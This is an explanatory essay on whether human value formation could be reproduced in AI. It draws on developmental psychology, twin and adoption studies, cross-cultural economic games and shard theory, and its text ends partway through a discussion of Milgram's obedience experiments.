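# Can the way humans form their values be learned and reproduced in a machine?

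## What would it mean to reproduce human value formation in a machine?

Human value formation is the process by which people acquire their values and later change them. A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and that shapes its choices across many situations, such as fairness or the welfare of one's children. People acquire values through inborn drives, learning, upbringing, culture and reflection. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people would want, are interested in this process because understanding it well enough might let them build a machine that comes to care about things the way a person does.

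A three-year-old gives a playmate one of her marbles, and her father tells her how kind that was. He praises her again the next time she does it. Two years later, she shares her sweets with a friend when no adult is around to notice. Psychologists call this change internalisation, in which a person comes to hold as their own a value that other people first enforced. *How Values Are Learned* (Grusec, 2019) places it within socialisation, the process by which older members of a group help newcomers acquire its values, norms and behaviour. For example, a father who stops to talk with his daughter about a homeless man they have just passed hopes she will adopt his way of thinking about such people.

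The praise may have done less than the father supposes. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) describes an experiment in which 96 children worked with a puppet to pull marbles out of an apparatus, which gave three marbles to the child and one to the puppet. When children evened out the marbles, some received a small gift, some were praised, and some got a neutral response. Once the gifts and praise stopped, the children who had received gifts shared less often. Those who had been praised kept sharing, but so did those who had received a neutral response, so praise does not explain why they continued. The experimenters kept only children who had shared in every training round, so all of them were willing sharers from the start. Ulber and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the motive was inborn or whether the children had internalised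 it during their first three years. Praise does seem to have an effect on older children. In a 1980 experiment that the paper summarises, five- to eight-year-olds whom adults had praised for giving later donated more of their winnings to poor children.

Someone who wanted to build a machine like the girl with the marbles could copy three things. The first is the finished value, "share equally", which could be written in as a rule or trained in until the machine complies. The second is the process, which would mean giving the machine something like a child's starting equipment and a child's kind of experience, and letting the value grow. The third is her capacity to keep revising her values. At ten she may decide that equal shares are unfair when one child did all the work, and at thirty she may extend her concern to strangers or to animals. A machine with only the finished value cannot work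 out what fairness requires in a case its makers never considered. A machine that goes through the process may develop values its makers dislike, as happens with some carefully raised children. And a machine able to revise its values could abandon the ones its makers cared about most.

### Reward, policy and preference

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning in which actions that led to reward become more likely. A reward is a number that the learner receives after it acts, and the reward function is the rule that assigns this number to what happens. The learner tries to make its total reward large over time. A policy is the rule that determines what the learner does in each situation. In people, the nearest thing to reward is pleasure and pain. An innate drive is an inborn source of either, such as hunger or pleasure at a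 friend's smile. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee, and is much narrower than a value.

To see how reward changes a policy, suppose a learner can either share or keep. It has a score for each action, $s$ for sharing and $k$ for keeping, and both start at zero. It shares with probability $e^{s}/(e^{s}+e^{k})$. After acting, it subtracts the average of its earlier rewards (zero at the start) from the new reward and multiplies the difference by the probability it had given to the other action. It adds the result to the score of the action it took and subtracts it from the other score.

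- It shares and hears praise (reward 1): the scores go from 0 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance of sharing rises from 50% to 73%.
- It shares again and hears nothing (reward 0): the scores shrink to 0.23 and −0.23, and the chance of sharing falls to 61%.

Nothing in those two lines amounts to caring about the playmate. Sharing increased when it was rewarded and decreased when the rewards stopped, which looks more like the behavior of the children who had earned gifts than that of the children who carried on regardless. Defenders of shard theory, who trace human values to simple rewards plus learning, think a much richer version of the same mechanism produces values in the full sense.

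Reinforcement learning also shapes the language models behind today's chatbots, but only late in their training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text; post-training then shapes how it behaves. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward function that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the model so that its answers score highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how other language models increasingly replace the human raters. The company Anthropic also trains its model Claude on a written statement of the values it intends the model to have, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Claude critiques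 and revises its own answers against these principles during training, so Anthropic does not rely on human ratings alone.

### What is a human value?

Anyone who wants to copy human values has to say what they are, and most alignment researchers have not. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in their place. Both figures warrant some caution. The sample grew out of four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, so frequent use of preferences was to be expected, and the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) searched the literature separately for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, and also found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably.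 They suggest treating values as the most general of these. In a particular situation, values give rise to goals, and preferences then rank the available options. The girl values fairness, her goal is to even up the marbles, and she prefers handing one over to keeping all three.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that defining values as preferences leaves out too much, because economists treat preference as a black box that turns situations into choices and hides the reasons. In a test called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds understand this rule but still often point at the tray with five. A machine that inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they want fewer treats.

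Black boxes also fail when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above a plot to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. On Sotala's reading, the change seemed acceptable because it cost landowners little and made air travel possible. A record of landowners' past choices would not be enough to work that out, because the judgment depends on knowing why people wanted to control their land. A machine that had stored only the old preference would lack this capacity for revision.

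Sotala's definition distinguishes reward, which an agent receives now, from a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state of the world onwards. For a hungry person, a kitchen with a full fridge ranks high even before they eat. Sotala proposes that the brain computes something like this, groups situations that have led to reward under a shared concept, and attaches a good or bad feeling to the concept. In this account, human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function through that feeling, which changes with context. For example, after enough happy experiences of sharing, the idea of sharing feels good in itself. Some concepts keep their appeal even if the original source of reward disappears. Sotala calls these intrinsic values, and calls those that lose their appeal instrumental values.

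This proposal is useful to a builder because it ties values to a kind of machinery that engineers already know how to build. Sotala acknowledges that it is unfinished. It is too unspecific to yield new predictions, and it does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. It focuses on what people like rather than what they merely want, which the brain handles separately, and Sotala offers this choice as a conjecture. It also does not explain in detail why a value like that of the girl with the marbles would last without reward. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, value estimates fall once the reward stops, as the chance of sharing did in the second line of the example above. Sotala calls the values that survive intrinsic, but does not detail what protects them.

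Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, instead asks what a machine ought to track. He distinguishes six candidates, which are easiest to tell apart by imagining a smoker with an AI assistant.

Gabriel considers six things a machine could be aligned with, which can be illustrated by an assistant that shops for a smoker. If the assistant follows his instructions, it orders exactly what he types, and he risks regretting what he asked for, as King Midas did. If it follows his intentions, it works out what he meant, which may still be foolish or cruel. If it follows his revealed preferences, the ones his behaviour shows, it keeps ordering a pack a day because that is what he buys. Gabriel objects that people often choose things that harm them, and that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less than they are entitled to. Informed preferences are what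 the smoker would want if he were rational and knew all the facts, but he could still want to hurt himself or someone else. An assistant that served his interests would protect his health, but its makers would still have to decide how much his interests count against his neighbour's. The last option is values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. Gabriel favours this option because it can combine the others, leaving the smoker free to direct his own life within limits that protect his children's health. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

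Gabriel points out that people can be mistaken about what is good, so no amount of data about their choices settles how a machine should behave. The same problem applies to copying the way people form their values, because human upbringing sometimes produces bigots and bullies, and a faithful copy of it could too.

### Why copy the process, and why not

Some alignment researchers want to study and copy human value formation because it is the one known process that regularly produces agents who care about others. They reason that since caring people exist, some mechanism must produce them. Evolution cannot have specified each attachment directly, because no genome describes a particular child's family. Instead, in their view, it supplied a learning process that builds attachments within a single lifetime, where scientists can observe it. Just as the Wright brothers did not need to breed birds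 to build an airplane, engineers would not need to rerun evolution to use what scientists learn about this process.

Sceptics reply that people treat each other decently partly because they have roughly similar amounts of power. Humans have a poor record with much weaker beings, such as farm animals, and a very capable machine would be the stronger party. Proponents point to parents, who have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and to people who give up meat for the animals' sake. These examples show that care can survive a large gap in power, but they fall well short of showing that it reliably does. Current AI systems also operate without the constraint of social norms and institutions, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem*. If laws, reputations and neighbours account for much of human decency, copying what goes on inside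 a child's head would leave out their influence.

Other researchers think a machine doesn't need to form values as humans do. It could learn what people value without sharing those values. This approach is called value learning, and one method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Or the machine could follow instructions. Burns and colleagues wrote "No need to solve human values" in 2023, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote. They aimed to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe, without first settling the philosophy. Gabriel describes the purest version, in which a person always gives clear direction and the machine only carries it out, like a tool. The appeal is that people stay in charge and can correct their mistakes as they notice them.

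Gabriel doubts that such direction will be available, because fast machines will meet unforeseen situations and have to act before anyone can instruct them. An obedient machine is also only as good as whoever commands it. Knowing a value is different from being motivated by it. *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) found that three-year-olds know the norm of equal sharing but give it little weight when sharing means giving something up. The weight grows with age, and better self-control does not explain the change. So a machine that only knows human values needs a further motive to act on them. Advocates of instruction-following can fairly answer that obedience would supply that motive and is far simpler to instil than the whole of morality.

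Even a machine with no values of its own may need a model of how human values form, because people's values change and a machine that serves them for long has to anticipate how. When Sotala's hypothetical value learner is unsure about a possible future, it estimates how rewarding a person would find life there and what value that person would then come to place on it. It needs a working model of value formation to do this.

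In practice, developers prepare for the possibility that training gets a model's values wrong. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to be ethical, which includes acting on good values, but as a safeguard they also ask it not to undermine human oversight of AI during the current period.

Reproducing human value formation in a machine raises three questions. Can scientists understand how people form values well enough to explain why one child keeps sharing when the rewards stop and another does not? Can engineers implement that process in a system that has no body, childhood or parents, or has artificial substitutes for them? And if a machine ends up with values unlike ours, by accident or by design, how would that affect the people who have to live with it?

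## What is known about where people's values come from?

Most psychologists who study why people's values differ measure them with a scheme that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Schwartz groups power and achievement as self-enhancement, which sits opposite self-transcendence, made up of benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general). Openness to change, made up of self-direction and stimulation, sits opposite conservation, made up of tradition, conformity and security. Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement. A salesman who spends every weekend winning clients has little time left for his neighbours, and he will tend to rank achievement above benevolence.

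People in very different countries rank these values in a similar order. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings from dozens of nations. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism came near the top almost everywhere, with power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom. Some of this agreement may come from people wanting to look kind on a questionnaire.

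Children have recognisable priorities by the age of seven. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, gave 174 pairs of Israeli twins twenty cartoon stickers with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful". Each child sorted the stickers by importance, with room for only two in the top group. A map of which stickers children tended to rank together looked much like Schwartz's circle for adults. However, the software started each sticker at the place the theory assigned to it, which made a match more likely.

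### Twins, adoption and heritability

Comparing identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of how much genetic differences contribute to differences in values. Identical twins have the same DNA sequence, fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose the differences among children come from genes ($A$), from whatever makes children in the same home alike ($C$), and from everything else, including careless sticker-sorting ($E$). Each is a share of the total, so they add up to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that twins always match, and 0 that they are no more alike than strangers. The two correlations should then be

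$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of $A$, so $A$ is twice the gap between them. For self-enhancement, Uzefovsky and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 and 0.28. That makes $A$ 0.34, $C$ 0.11 and $E$ 0.55. The same arithmetic for all four groups of values gives:

| Values | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | $A$ | $C$ | $E$ |
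|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Conservation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.69 |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

A share cannot be negative, so the negative estimates show how noisy the data are, with only 62 identical pairs in the sample. Uzefovsky and colleagues fitted a statistical model that rules out negative shares, and put the genetic share at 47% for self-enhancement, 31% for conservation, 29% for self-transcendence and zero for openness. The 47% is well above the 34% in the table because they dropped $C$ from the model, which fitted about as well without it, and $C$'s share was then counted as part of $A$. With $C$ left in, the genetic share for self-enhancement could lie anywhere between zero and 61%.

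Many twin studies, taken together, support some genetic influence on values. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published ones. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values, and the shared home generally had weaker effects than genes. Statistically significant estimates of the genetic share ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Leaving out the non-significant estimates pushes this range upwards.

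Geneticists call $A$ the heritability of a trait. It describes differences within a particular group of people, so a heritability of 34% does not mean that a third of one girl's ambition came from her genes. Heritability also doesn't limit how much a trait can change. Height is highly heritable, yet South Koreans grew much taller during the twentieth century as their diet improved. And a value that everybody held equally would have a heritability of zero, even if genes were wholly responsible for it, because there would be no differences to explain. Nearly all parents care about their children, so twin studies reveal little about why they do.

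The figure also depends on how researchers measure the trait. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* cites several studies in which genes accounted for about half of the variation in adults' altruism, empathy and social responsibility. Estimates are lower when real money is at stake. *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior* cites a heritability of 31% for adult twins' donations to a charity. In the trust game, a player chooses how much money to send to a stranger, who receives a multiplied amount and may return some or none of it. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives heritability estimates for this game of 20% for Swedish twins and 10% for American twins, though the Swedish figure could plausibly be as low as 3%. Measurement error may explain some of the drop, because one decision in one game is a poor measure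 of a person's generosity and the twin calculation counts measurement error as $E$.

Critics of twin studies object that parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate $A$. But people also tend to marry partners who share their political values, so on those traits fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, which makes $A$ too low. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that culture passed from parents to children can look just like genetic inheritance unless researchers have data on separated families.

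Adoption studies help separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing, because adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compares 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. Parents influenced most of the seven attitudes it covers through both genes and the home. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. *Pre-birth Factors, Post-birth Factors, and Voting* reports that Swedish adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents had voted, and also if their adoptive parents had. Twins who grew up apart provide another check, and *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism among them.

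These designs make it hard to deny that genes affect values, but the details remain unsettled. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) reports on 1,440 German twin families, including the twins' parents and siblings. Authoritarianism here means a preference for security and convention, and social dominance means a preference for some groups ranking above others. Genes contributed to both. Parents also passed on authoritarianism through upbringing, but their non-genetic influence on social dominance was negligible. The researchers expected genes to matter more as people grew from 15 to 27 but found no significant increase, whereas earlier work on conservatism had found genetic influence only after age 20. They measured each trait with just four questions, so they could have missed a modest change.

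Genes more plausibly influence values through temperament than by encoding opinions about taxes or the Sabbath. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, gave people a score based on many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood. The relationship between people's scores and their priorities changed smoothly around Schwartz's circle of values, rising on one side and falling on the other. Genes can also influence values through how other people respond to a child. In an example from Uzefovsky and colleagues, a naturally curious girl comes to value openness more because her parents and teachers encourage her. A twin study would attribute the effect of that encouragement to her genes.

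### What infants bring with them

Twin studies measure how people differ, so they cannot show what nearly all children start with. Experiments with infants come closer to showing this. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) had a stranger drop pieces of fruit onto a tray and try unsuccessfully to reach them while a 19-month-old watched. Of 24 infants, 14 picked up a piece and handed it over. When the stranger threw the fruit down on purpose and did not reach for it, only 1 of 24 handed any over. In a second experiment, parents brought their infants in just before a meal, and 9 of 24 still gave fruit away. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit to the reaching stranger handed over every piece, even though the stranger never asked aloud or offered anything in return.

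About half of the infants who saw the stranger reaching gave nothing, and family background was related to which infants gave. In the researchers' statistical model, infants from cultures that emphasize connection to others, such as Asian and Hispanic cultures, gave fruit on about 31 percentage points more of the trials. Having siblings added about 14 points. Meltzoff argues in I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The experiment could not test that because the researchers did not observe the families at home. They also had no data on income, and they urge caution because the sample was small.

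Infants might prefer those who help before they can do much helping themselves. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet struggling to climb a hill, with one character who pushed it up and another who pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Critics suggested that the babies simply liked whichever character they associated with the climber's happy bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested the two explanations against each other in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal.

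Other laboratories have struggled to repeat the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the preference using a related show, in which a puppet struggles to open a box, and failed both times (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015). In the largest test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the hill show, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

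That is strong evidence against the hill result at 5.5 to 10.5 months, but it does not settle whether infants judge others at all. In 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a preference in slightly older babies. It used a scene with a ball and measured where the babies looked instead of what they grabbed, which may be a more sensitive measure. So far, the evidence that toddlers are willing to help is much stronger than the evidence for moral judgment in the first year, and even those toddlers had already received a year and a half of care from other people.

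### Upbringing and culture

Parents try to pass on their values, and children adopt some and reject others. *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994), by Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow, is the best-known account of why. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which kind of discipline works best, and favoured reasoning over punishment. Grusec and Goodnow argued that the child's response matters as much as the method. The child first has to perceive the parent's message accurately, which is hard when it is vague or changes from day to day. She is then more likely to accept it if the demand seems fair, if she wants to please the parent, and if the value feels like her own idea. For example, a boy whose father shouts at him for hitting his little sister may think he deserved it, but if his father shouts at him for keeping his own birthday present,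 he may learn only that his father is in a bad mood.

This account helps explain how parents could matter even though twin studies find so little effect of the shared home. $C$ includes only influences that make siblings *more alike*. If a mother's talk about charity inspires one twin and annoys the other, it has affected both, but its effect counts toward $E$.

The home's influence is easier to see where it shapes daily routine. In the Israeli sample, children from religious families scored higher on conservation than other children (3.35 against 3.13 on a five-point scale) and lower on openness (2.76 against 2.97). Observant families pray before meals and leave the television off on the Sabbath, so their children live with these priorities every day. Seven-year-olds do not choose their family's religion, and Uzefovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that religion shapes values more than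 values draw people to religion. That is reasonable for the children, but their parents may have chosen an observant life partly because of a temperament that the children inherited.

Economic games can show how much values differ between cultures, which most twin studies cannot do because they take their families from a single country. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported results from fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer. In two New Guinea groups, the Au and the Gnau, people often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting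 a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

Groups that traded more in markets, and whose work depended more on cooperation, tended to make larger offers. Whaling, for example, takes a boat crew that has to divide the catch. The comparison covered only fifteen societies, so the pattern could have other causes. People did not behave as purely selfish players would in any of the fifteen.

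Children seem to grow into these local norms in middle childhood. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), House, Silk and colleagues compared children in six societies. When sharing meant giving something up, the youngest children behaved much alike, and older children moved towards the behaviour of adults in their own society. In *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (2015), Crittenden and Zes found that Hadza children in Tanzania also shared more often, and gave more, as they got older. They favoured relatives, but in most pairs who shared, each child gave to the other. Repayment and reputation can sustain such sharing, so it is weaker evidence that children value sharing for its own sake than infants giving fruit to a stranger.

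### Change in adult life

Adults' values are fairly stable, though they do change. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), and people who ranked high on a value at the start mostly still ranked high at the end. Values stay stable partly because people choose surroundings that suit them. In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tracked police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. All the groups had values that suited their new setting from early on. The migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed the clearest adjustment afterwards.

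Reflection can change values too. The psychologist Milton Rokeach showed American students that their peers ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that people with that ranking care more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, these students ranked equality higher than a comparison group did, and more of them responded to an appeal from a civil rights organisation (*Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior*, 1971). The session worked by showing students a conflict between two things they already cared about, without any reward. A model of value formation based only on praise and punishment would have trouble explaining this result.

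### When the process goes differently

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and disregard for others, and early signs of it are strongly heritable. Viding, Blair and colleagues, in *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds* (2005), used teachers' ratings of several thousand pairs of British twins and found a heritability of 67% for extreme levels of callous and unemotional traits. Upbringing also matters, as Hyde, Waller and colleagues found when they followed 561 adopted children in *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (2016). Children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous as toddlers, but frequent praise and warmth from the adoptive mother reduced this inherited risk.

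People with psychopathic traits often know the rules. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), asked prison inmates to pick out which acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Inmates' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. People with psychopathic traits are a more extreme case of what the three-year-olds showed when they knew the norm of equal sharing but gave it little weight.

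Early brain damage can affect moral knowledge as well as behaviour. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults with early injuries to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One had been run over at fifteen months, and the other had had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, but they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and reasoned about moral dilemmas like much younger children. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what they ought to do. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the early injuries had prevented these two from acquiring that knowledge. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a good home is not enough when brain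 damage prevents a child from learning from it.

### What a mechanism has to explain

Any proposed mechanism has to explain how children can grow up with the values of the Machiguenga or of Lamalera whalers, depending on who raises them. It also has to explain why people in dozens of countries rank benevolence near the top of their values and power near the bottom. If children simply copied the values around them, that would explain the variety, but it would explain the agreement only if all human societies face such similar problems that they settle on similar answers.

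Genes influence how conservative people are, even though a genome cannot describe a political party. They could do so by setting how easily a child is frightened, how much she enjoys novelty or how strongly another person's distress affects her, while experience supplies the particular party, church or playmate she responds to. Critics of shard theory cite the heritability of values as evidence against it, but the theory is built on inborn rewards and could account for heritability if those rewards are stronger in some children than in others. Its proponents would still have to show how differences in such simple feelings lead to differences in abstract values such as a belief in equality.

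## Can simple rewards and learning explain human values?

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how learning from a few crude inborn rewards could produce the whole range of adult values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley, published it online in September 2022. Pope hopes it will help people build machines with human values. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, he compares the task to copying a painting. A second painter will make visible mistakes, but may reproduce qualities that nobody thought to ask for, such as the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which a pixel-perfect photograph loses. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather repeat the process that produced them.

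The theory defines a value as a contextual influence on decisions, meaning something learned that pushes a person towards certain choices in situations that activate it. A shard is a bundle of such influences that grew out of similar rewards. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, a friend's smile triggers an inborn reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After this has happened enough times, the person has a friendship shard.

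This definition is broad enough to make a taste for juice a value. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose work on the brain influenced the theory, thinks "desires" would be a better word. The theory therefore has to explain how an influence tied to particular situations can turn into something like fairness, which matters to people across many situations.

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

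- The fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is mostly random at birth, so people have to learn nearly everything it comes to represent.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will see, hear and feel next, and learns from its mistakes. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the world supplies the right answers without a teacher.
- Simple inborn circuits detect things like sugar on the tongue and strengthen whatever brain activity came just before.

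### A baby learns to like juice

The main example in the theory is a baby who drinks from a juice pouch. At first she has a few reflexes and otherwise moves more or less at random. One day she happens to grab the pouch and gets some juice into her mouth. The sugar sets off an inborn reward, which strengthens the brain activity of the previous moments, including the activity involved in seeing the pouch and moving her arm. She is then more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one. This strengthening is crude, so it also reinforces a kick that happened at the same time, but that habit fades because kicking does not reliably bring juice.

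Meanwhile, she builds a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, by predicting what she will see. She learns that a pouch still exists when it is behind her, so she can turn round to get the juice, and the reward strengthens turning round as well. Later she can imagine an action and predict its result before moving. If the imagined result includes juice, she becomes more likely to carry out the plan. Her liking for juice now affects what she does even when no pouch is in sight.

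She also likes being near her father, and the two likings can favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe the shards as "bidding" for plans, which is a figure of speech for how learned influences combine. They give no formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, b_i(p)$$

Here $b_i(p)$ is how strongly influence $i$ favours plan $p$, and $a_i(c)$ is how active that influence is in situation $c$. Suppose staying with her father scores 1 and fetching juice scores 3 times the activity of the juice influence. While she is playing and barely thinking about juice, that activity is 0.2, so fetching juice scores 0.6 and she stays. When her brother walks past with a pouch, the activity rises to 1, so fetching juice scores 3 and she runs to the kitchen. In the standard economic model, an agent weighs outcomes by fixed preferences, so seeing the pouch would change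 her choice only if she learned something new from it.

### Why she wants juice and not reward

Pope and Turner think the baby comes to want juice itself, rather than wanting it as a way to get the reward signal in her brain. When the sugar arrived, her brain was representing a pouch and a grabbing movement. It had no concept of a reward signal, so there was no thought about reward to strengthen. By the time she is old enough to read about brain chemistry, she already judges plans by whether they lead to juice, her father and her friends. If someone offers her an electrode that would stimulate her reward circuits all day, she refuses because she can foresee a life without those things.

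David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) uses the same reasoning to explain why most people never try heroin, though they know it is intensely rewarding. They foresee that it would create a craving strong enough to crowd out everything else they care about. In another of Udell's examples, a student turns down the most prestigious law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse.

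These cases suggest how a value could last after the original reward stops, which Sotala's account left open. Someone who cares about a thing can avoid situations that would make her stop caring. But this takes foresight, so it cannot explain much about why a five-year-old keeps sharing her sweets after the praise ends. To explain that, shard theorists would have to find a reward that continues, such as her friend's smile.

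Some animal experiments appear to count against the theory. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch them on with a lever. Some rats pressed until they were exhausted and ignored food even when starving. A shard theorist can answer that the rats were pressing the lever when the reward came, so they learned to seek lever-pressing. That answer is consistent, but it means the theory can explain both the person who refuses heroin and the addict who cannot stop, so neither case tests it very well.

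### What the genes can and cannot reach

Pope and Turner also argue that evolution could not have written most human values directly into the brain. To make people fear death itself, for example, genes would have to build a circuit that becomes active when someone thinks about death. But children learn the concept of death from experience, and different children's brains will store it in different neurons, so genes could not wire a circuit to the right place before birth. Engineers who want an AI to care about trees have the same difficulty, because they cannot know before training how the network will represent a tree.

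Genes can, however, connect circuits to the senses, because the nerves from the eye and the tongue are in predictable places. People could therefore be born with a detector for sweet tastes or cute faces. On this view, genes can't build a detector for the thought of cheating on one's partner or of another person's high status, so evolution would have had to make people care about such things indirectly, through simple rewards and learning.

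An inborn circuit could find a person's concept of other people if that concept developed in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit aimed at the usual place would miss the concept in their brains, yet they care about other people too.

Turner has since become less confident. He raised his estimate of the chance that genes directly reach several such concepts from 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. Genes might be able to do something similar in the cortex. The argument still makes it unlikely that genes specify values concept by concept, but it no longer rules out that they help determine where some of those concepts form.

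### Drowning children and electric shocks

Pope and Turner apply the theory to a puzzle about altruism. Most people would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few send what the clothes cost to save a child abroad. According to the theory, people learned to help in situations where they could see someone in distress and were rewarded by that person's relief or a parent's approval. Seeing a child drowning closely resembles those situations and strongly activates the urge to help, while reading a charity's letter does not resemble them much.

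This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Human ancestors lived in small groups, so evolution may have favoured feelings that respond to people nearby. The rescuer at the pond can also be sure that help will work, and bystanders would condemn anyone who walked past. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by comparing people whose parents praised them for giving to distant strangers with people whose parents did not. Shard theory predicts that distance would matter less to the first group, but so do most theories in which upbringing matters.

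The theory also offers an explanation for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. About 65% continued to the highest level. The share fell to 40% when the man sat in the same room, 30% when volunteers had to press his hand onto a metal plate, and about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

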